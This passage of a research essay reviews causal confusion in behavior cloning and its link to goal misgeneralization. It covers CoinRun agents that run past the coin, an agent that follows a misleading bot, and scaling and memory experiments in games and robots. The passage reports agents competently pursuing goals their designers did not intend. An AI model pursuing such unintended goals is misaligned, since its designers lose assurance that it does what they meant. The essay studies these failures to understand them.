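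If the features are not separate, hiding one variable can remove a cause along with a nuisance. To test this, de Haan and colleagues used a fixed random rotation to mix MountainCar's three inputs. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the method ran policies, and from −140 to −165 when it queried the expert.

In all these experiments the researchers had added the nuisance variable themselves, and they acknowledge that the repair had not been tested in realistic settings. Wen and colleagues, who included Jayaraman, later tried it on their six robot tasks, where the nuisance arises from the observation history. It couldn't run on two of them because the observations had too many dimensions. On the other four it scored lower than plain cloning from the same history, such as 145 against 293 on Hopper and 474 against 592 on a walking robot. They attribute the low scores to a failure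 to learn separate features. I think this is the most important evidence against the repair as a practical method, though it is little evidence about whether the diagnosis is right.

### Is the problem really causal?

Spencer and colleagues accept that cloned policies come to rely on past actions, but deny that a confounder is the cause. Observations $s$ and actions $a$ are unconfounded if $P(a\mid do(s))=P(a\mid s)$, meaning that setting the observation would produce the same actions as seeing it. In the 2019 experiments the learner observes every relevant variable, so they find no true confounder. With unlimited data that covers all states, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute the failures to limited data, or to a network that can't match the expert, and call the result feedback-driven covariate shift. The learner relies on features that predict the action well but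 change once its own actions feed back into them.

As far as I can tell, the two sides are describing different pairs of variables. The light alone is confounded with braking, since both depend on the earlier pedestrian. But a clone also observes the pedestrian's position, and given both, the correct prediction doesn't depend on the light. No hidden variable prevents the clone from learning this, but it needs enough frames in which the light and the pedestrian predict different actions.

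A careful driver never has a pedestrian two meters ahead with the brake light off, so recording that driver for another million hours still wouldn't meet the condition that the data cover all states. "Limited data" can therefore also mean that some states are missing, however many recordings there are.

Experiments disagree on whether giving a cloned policy the previous action as input harms it. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues reported that such a policy for the walking robot Walker2d did not improve at all, even with up to 300,000 samples. Spencer and colleagues report that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments with stronger optimization and different model classes. With 25 expert trajectories per task, their Walker2d clone scored 4,451 with the previous action and 5,349 without it, compared with 5,496 for the expert. On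 MountainCar, including the previous action did no harm (−105.4 with it, −107.8 without). On Ant, a four-legged robot, including it lowered the score from 3,353 to 2,919. The drops on Walker2d and Ant are both smaller than the reported spread.

This favors the objection, at least for Walker2d, where a clone did fairly well despite the planted variable. But the experts were trained with different algorithms, and the comparison that adds the previous action doesn't include Hopper or any Atari game.

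Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain when cloning produces a policy that copies the previous action. Such a policy is wrong only when the expert changes action, so if that happens on 1% of frames, its error is 1%. Suppose the best policy that training can find by attending to the road has an error of 2%, because images are hard to interpret or the expert is noisy. Cloning then selects the copycat, however much data there is. If the network could match the expert exactly, the road-watching policy would have zero error, and cloning would select it instead. Jayaraman also co-wrote this paper, and its argument is close to Spencer and colleagues' point about networks that can't match the expert.

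Both sides therefore agree on a good deal. The 2019 paper itself describes causal confusion as an effect of distribution shift, and the 2018 version states that the variables are fully observed. They differ more clearly on two predictions:

- **Whether better data and networks are enough.** Spencer and colleagues predict that a planted nuisance variable becomes harmless once the network is flexible enough and the data cover all states. The 2018 version called correlates in the demonstrations "impossible to distinguish from true causes", which implies the opposite. The 2019 paper says only that it is "usually very difficult", and that is compatible with the objection.
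- **Whether to hide inputs.** The 2019 repair removes the previous action. Spencer and colleagues would keep it and correct for the states that the learner visits, because smooth control often depends on past actions. Where the previous action really does influence the expert, hiding it should hurt. Neither paper compares the two remedies.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine don't appear to have published a direct reply, although the two groups had been in contact. According to the papers' acknowledgements, Drew Bagnell, a co-author of the objection, gave feedback on a draft of the 2019 paper, and Levine and Jayaraman had discussions with Spencer and colleagues. The closest thing to a response is the related-work section of *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022). It describes the 2019 paper as assuming a fully observed state and lists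 Spencer and colleagues among those who discussed the same problem "under various names", but doesn't dispute their argument. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) also treats the competing terms as names for variations of one problem.

### When the expert knows something the learner doesn't

Spencer and colleagues concede that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of honking that a human driver hears but the car's cameras can't detect.

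Vuorio and colleagues use a small gambling problem to show what goes wrong. One of five levers is special. The expert knows which one, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A pull produces a positive signal with probability 3/4 if the lever is special and 1/4 if it isn't. The learner sees past pulls and signals, but not which lever is special.

Suppose the learner starts by pulling lever 1 at random and gets a negative signal. That signal is three times as likely from an ordinary lever as from the special one, so the learner should now consider lever 1 a third as likely as each other lever to be special. But in the demonstrations, a pull of lever 1 is also evidence that it is special, because the expert pulls the special lever six times as often as any given ordinary one. A perfect clone applies the same inference to its own random pull. It multiplies 1/3 by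 6 and treats lever 1 as twice as likely as each other lever to be special, despite the negative signal. More demonstrations don't help, because cloning converges to this behavior.

The correction treats the learner's own past actions as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden variable, and updates only on the signals. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), two of whom had co-written the objection, reach the same formula in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their version of the problem, cloning matched the expert under some settings, but under others it kept repeating its first pull and was right only one time in five, even after 2,000 steps. A method that learned from its own actions matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information.

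## Does causal confusion explain goal misgeneralization, and does more data cure it?

A cloned policy that follows the wrong cue usually fails visibly, as when a car doesn't stop or a robot falls over. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The 2019 paper on causal confusion doesn't discuss goals. Others later linked the two failures because both begin with a correlation that holds during training but not afterward.

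### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally went past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

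The reward function was correct. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favored the first over the second, and the agent seems to have learned the easier one. (It didn't ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.)

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent's two networks had learned: the policy, and a "critic" that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the policy had learned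 to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

Their formal definition separates this from ordinary failure by comparing how probable the agent's path $\tau$ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and if it came from a fixed rule with no goal, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new setting is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and 0.067 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

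Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The system's behavior must fit some unintended goal, and the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

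### One failure or two?

Goal misgeneralization can be seen as a form of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a correlate of the true cause, probably because the correlate is easier to learn. A driving model may rely on the brake light, which accompanies braking, instead of the pedestrian who causes the driver to brake. Similarly, a game-playing agent may pursue the end of the level, which accompanies the coin, instead of the coin that causes the reward. If the correlate defines what counts as success, the agent learns the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods for finding relationships that hold across varied environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward.

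One of Shah and colleagues' examples is close to imitation. An agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training another bot visited them in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe its negative rewards. The bot's route had predicted reward during training without causing it. By contrast, when the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck.

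A spurious cue can also become a goal through a learned reward function. In preference-based reward learning, people compare pairs of behaviors, and a network learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. If the preferred behaviors share an irrelevant feature, the network may reward that feature, and a policy trained on the reward will pursue it competently. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that policies trained on rewards learned from preferences behaved badly in robot control tasks, and attributed this to causal confusion. I put limited weight on this finding because the reward models were trained on few comparisons and could have generalized poorly for that reason alone. The problem also differs from CoinRun's, where the reward was correct, because here the policy is optimizing a wrong reward.

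The first reason to treat the two failures as distinct is that they differ in competence. A car that waits for its own brake light can't do a basic part of driving, while the CoinRun agent does everything well except choose where to go. Many of the clones in the imitation experiments differ from the CoinRun agent in the same way. It's hard to name a goal that a walking robot achieves by keeping its knee extended until it falls over. The car is a less clear case because it still steers and keeps its lane. A little tuning might also teach it to brake for pedestrians, so it could meet Shah and colleagues' condition on capability, but it isn't obviously pursuing a goal when it fails to stop.

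A second difference is that the clone breaks the correlation itself, because its failure to brake keeps the brake light off, whereas in CoinRun the designers broke it by moving the coin. This difference doesn't hold in general, because Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in agents that changed their own situation. In one grid world, an agent earned 1 point per apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, each of which destroyed one monster. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

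The difference that matters most is whether practice in the training environment would reveal the mistake:

| Case | What the policy follows | What breaks the correlation | Does practice in training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light | The light on its own dashboard | The policy's failure to brake | Yes |
| CoinRun | The right-hand end of the level | Designers move the coin | No |
| Spheres | The other bot | Designers replace the bot | No |
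| Monsters | Shields, even when useless | The agent destroys the monsters | Only if episodes are long enough |

The reward-based version of the 2019 repair relies on a confused policy earning low reward when it is run. A policy that waits for its own brake light before braking, for example, would do badly on its first run. The CoinRun agent learned entirely from practice, but going right earned it the full reward whenever it reached the end of the level. The agent could not move the coin, so only the designers could make the change that would distinguish getting the coin from going right.

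Causal confusion, broadly defined as a mistake about which of two correlated things matters, therefore covers both failures. The narrower 2019 account does not explain CoinRun, which has no expert whose competence maintains the correlation. Even the broad definition leaves out half of goal misgeneralization, which is that the agent keeps its skills after the change. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to training varied enough to produce robust skills.

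### Which data would help

CoinRun's training levels varied in layout, obstacles and enemies, which is presumably why the agent could play new ones, but the position of the coin did not vary. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and higher percentages helped further.

The 2% figure is not a general rule. In a maze game, the researchers first kept the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

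A large model can also infer the wrong goal from ambiguous examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but in every sample the model asked at least one question before answering.

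More data of every kind might still not be enough if the demonstrators knew something missing from the record, as in the five-lever gambling problem. Suppose a car's cameras show whether the wipers are on, but not whether the road is slippery, which the human driver feels through the steering wheel. With the wipers on, the driver slows down 90% of the time if the road is slippery and 25% of the time if it isn't. In a mountain town, 80% of the frames with wipers on come from slippery roads, so the driver slows down in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77% of them. In a coastal town, only 20% of those frames come from slippery roads, so the driver slows down in 38% of them.

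A clone whose only input is the wipers, trained on equal numbers of such frames from both towns, learns to slow down 57.5% of the time. That rate is wrong in both towns, and more recordings in the same proportions would only make the estimate of it more precise. Including data from the town where the car will later drive doesn't solve the problem unless the clone can distinguish the towns.

The worry about large models is that they learn mostly by predicting fixed data like this, and engineers then use them where their outputs change what happens next. Relying on a correlate is often fine for prediction but not for action, since switching off the wipers doesn't dry the road. The main open question in this argument is whether later training, in which the model acts and receives feedback, corrects what the first stage got wrong or only teaches it new correlates.

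One reply is that a big enough network can often infer the missing variable. In the example, it might recognize the town from its buildings. But this works only when the data contains such clues.

Another reply is that models can learn causation from text. Language models train on textbooks, scientific papers and everyday explanations of what causes what, and people also learn most of their causal knowledge this way rather than from their own experiments. A model could learn from text that wipers don't make roads slippery, and modest practice might then get it to act accordingly. This seems plausible to me, though a model that explains causation correctly when asked may still rely on a correlate when it acts.

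Roman Leventov raised a different objection in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He argued that causal confusion is much more a problem of capability than of alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the goals its designers intend. His view fits the brake-light car but fits CoinRun poorly, because that agent was already capable, and jumping better would only get it to the wrong place faster.

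### What larger models and datasets have done

The copycat problem, in which a policy copies its past actions, is a good test of whether scale helps. Many tasks require memory, but memory also gives the policy the misleading cue.

In 2025, researchers were still designing special remedies for causal confusion. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used eye tracking to record where people looked while they played Atari games or drove in a simulator. They turned each recording into a mask that is bright where the person was looking around that moment, and trained the policy on

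$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GP}}$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's image features are most active. The policy needs gaze data only during training. Some of the Atari images displayed the previous action, as in the 2019 experiments. The idea is that players look at the game rather than at the displayed action.

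GABRIL's improvement over plain cloning was about 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in the driving simulator. If the next best method had added 10 points in each, GABRIL would have added about 28 in Atari and 18 in driving. These percentages don't measure how close the policies came to human play. The method also assumes that people look only at what matters, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that experts sometimes get distracted. The experiments used 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of driving, so they provide little evidence about whether a much larger dataset would have made gaze unnecessary.

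The misleading cue can also come from the robot's current surroundings rather than the past. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot policy's performance fell sharply when its surroundings changed slightly, because the policy had learned to use them as well as the target.

The most direct evidence that scale helps comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate human players, using more than 8,300 hours of recordings from over 40 games. They began with a toy version of the braking problem, in which the inputs include an obstacle and the policy's own previous brake light. A linear policy can solve this task, but standard gradient descent on a linear model failed to find it. With deeper, nonlinear networks and more data, the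 policies relied more on the obstacle.

This complicates the earlier dispute about whether causal confusion comes from missing data or from a network that can't represent the expert's policy. The simplest network could represent a good policy, but training didn't find it. Extra depth seems to have helped by making the right policy easier to find.

In the full-scale experiments, with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Yue and colleagues' measure of causal reasoning rose with both model size and training data. They call scale a "practical, robust solution" to causal confusion. "Robust" seems too strong to me for a trend within one family of models. In their abstract, they limit the toy result to "some types of causal reasoning", and a rising score doesn't mean the largest model is free of the problem.

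In the same project, the policy received its own previous actions as input, which the 2019 fix would hide. Without them, it acted continuously instead of pausing or holding a direction as people do. Larger models also didn't learn every goal from the recordings. In one level, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door, but many of the human players had pressed them in passing while turning around. The 1.2-billion-parameter model pressed all three in about 20% of trials, and in about 80% when a text instruction told it to press them. When a goal is hard to infer from behavior, stating it can take much less work than collecting more demonstrations.

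The most relevant work on real robots is *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), from Physical Intelligence, with Levine and Finn among the authors. It added two kinds of memory to π0.6, a later model in the same series as π0.5. A video encoder summarizes recent camera images, covering up to 54 seconds in the tests. For longer tasks, the model keeps updating a short written summary of what it has done. This was enough for jobs of up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen.

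Without memory, π0.6 often had to guess. It had a 25% chance of opening the right drawer after a person hid an object in one of four, and a 50% chance of deciding correctly whether to add another scoop of coffee. The version with memory performed well across these tests. It also matched the original on difficult tasks that don't need memory, such as folding shirts and assembling boxes. This second result matters more for causal confusion, because several earlier robot policies got worse when researchers gave them a history, as we would expect from copying.

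Torne and colleagues did not use a special training objective to discourage copying. They suggest that the large and diverse training data may have made one unnecessary. The robot recordings varied in quality, speed and control frequency, and the model also trained on internet video, so a correlation that held in one part of the data was less likely to hold throughout.

That is a reasonable hypothesis, but none of the experiments isolates it. That would require training the same model on an equally large but more uniform dataset. In the closest comparison, a model given video memory only in the last stage of training, on the target task, used its memory noticeably less well. But that model started from a π0.6 already trained on the same diverse robot data, so the comparison shows the value of training with memory from early on, not the value of diversity. The encoder's design may also have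 helped, since it passes on only a representation of the current moment that incorporates information from the past.

Some of the data addressed copying more directly. When the robot misjudged the height of a chopstick or pulled a fridge door from the wrong side, a person stepped in and showed the right movement. The researchers kept the failed attempt in the model's memory while training on these corrections. These recordings resemble the 2% of CoinRun levels in which the coin was somewhere else, because the previous action is a bad guide to the next one. The robot learned to change its approach after a failure, and it benefited far more from the corrections than a version without memory did.

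All this data did not prevent a problem with a simpler version of the written memory, which gave the model a list of all its past instructions to itself. Human demonstrators rarely fail, so in training an instruction such as "pick up bowl" usually appeared once before the next step. When the robot failed several times, the list filled with repetitions unlike anything in the recordings, and performance dropped significantly. Torne and colleagues fixed this by having the model keep a summary that leaves out failed attempts and records the bowl only after the robot has picked it up.
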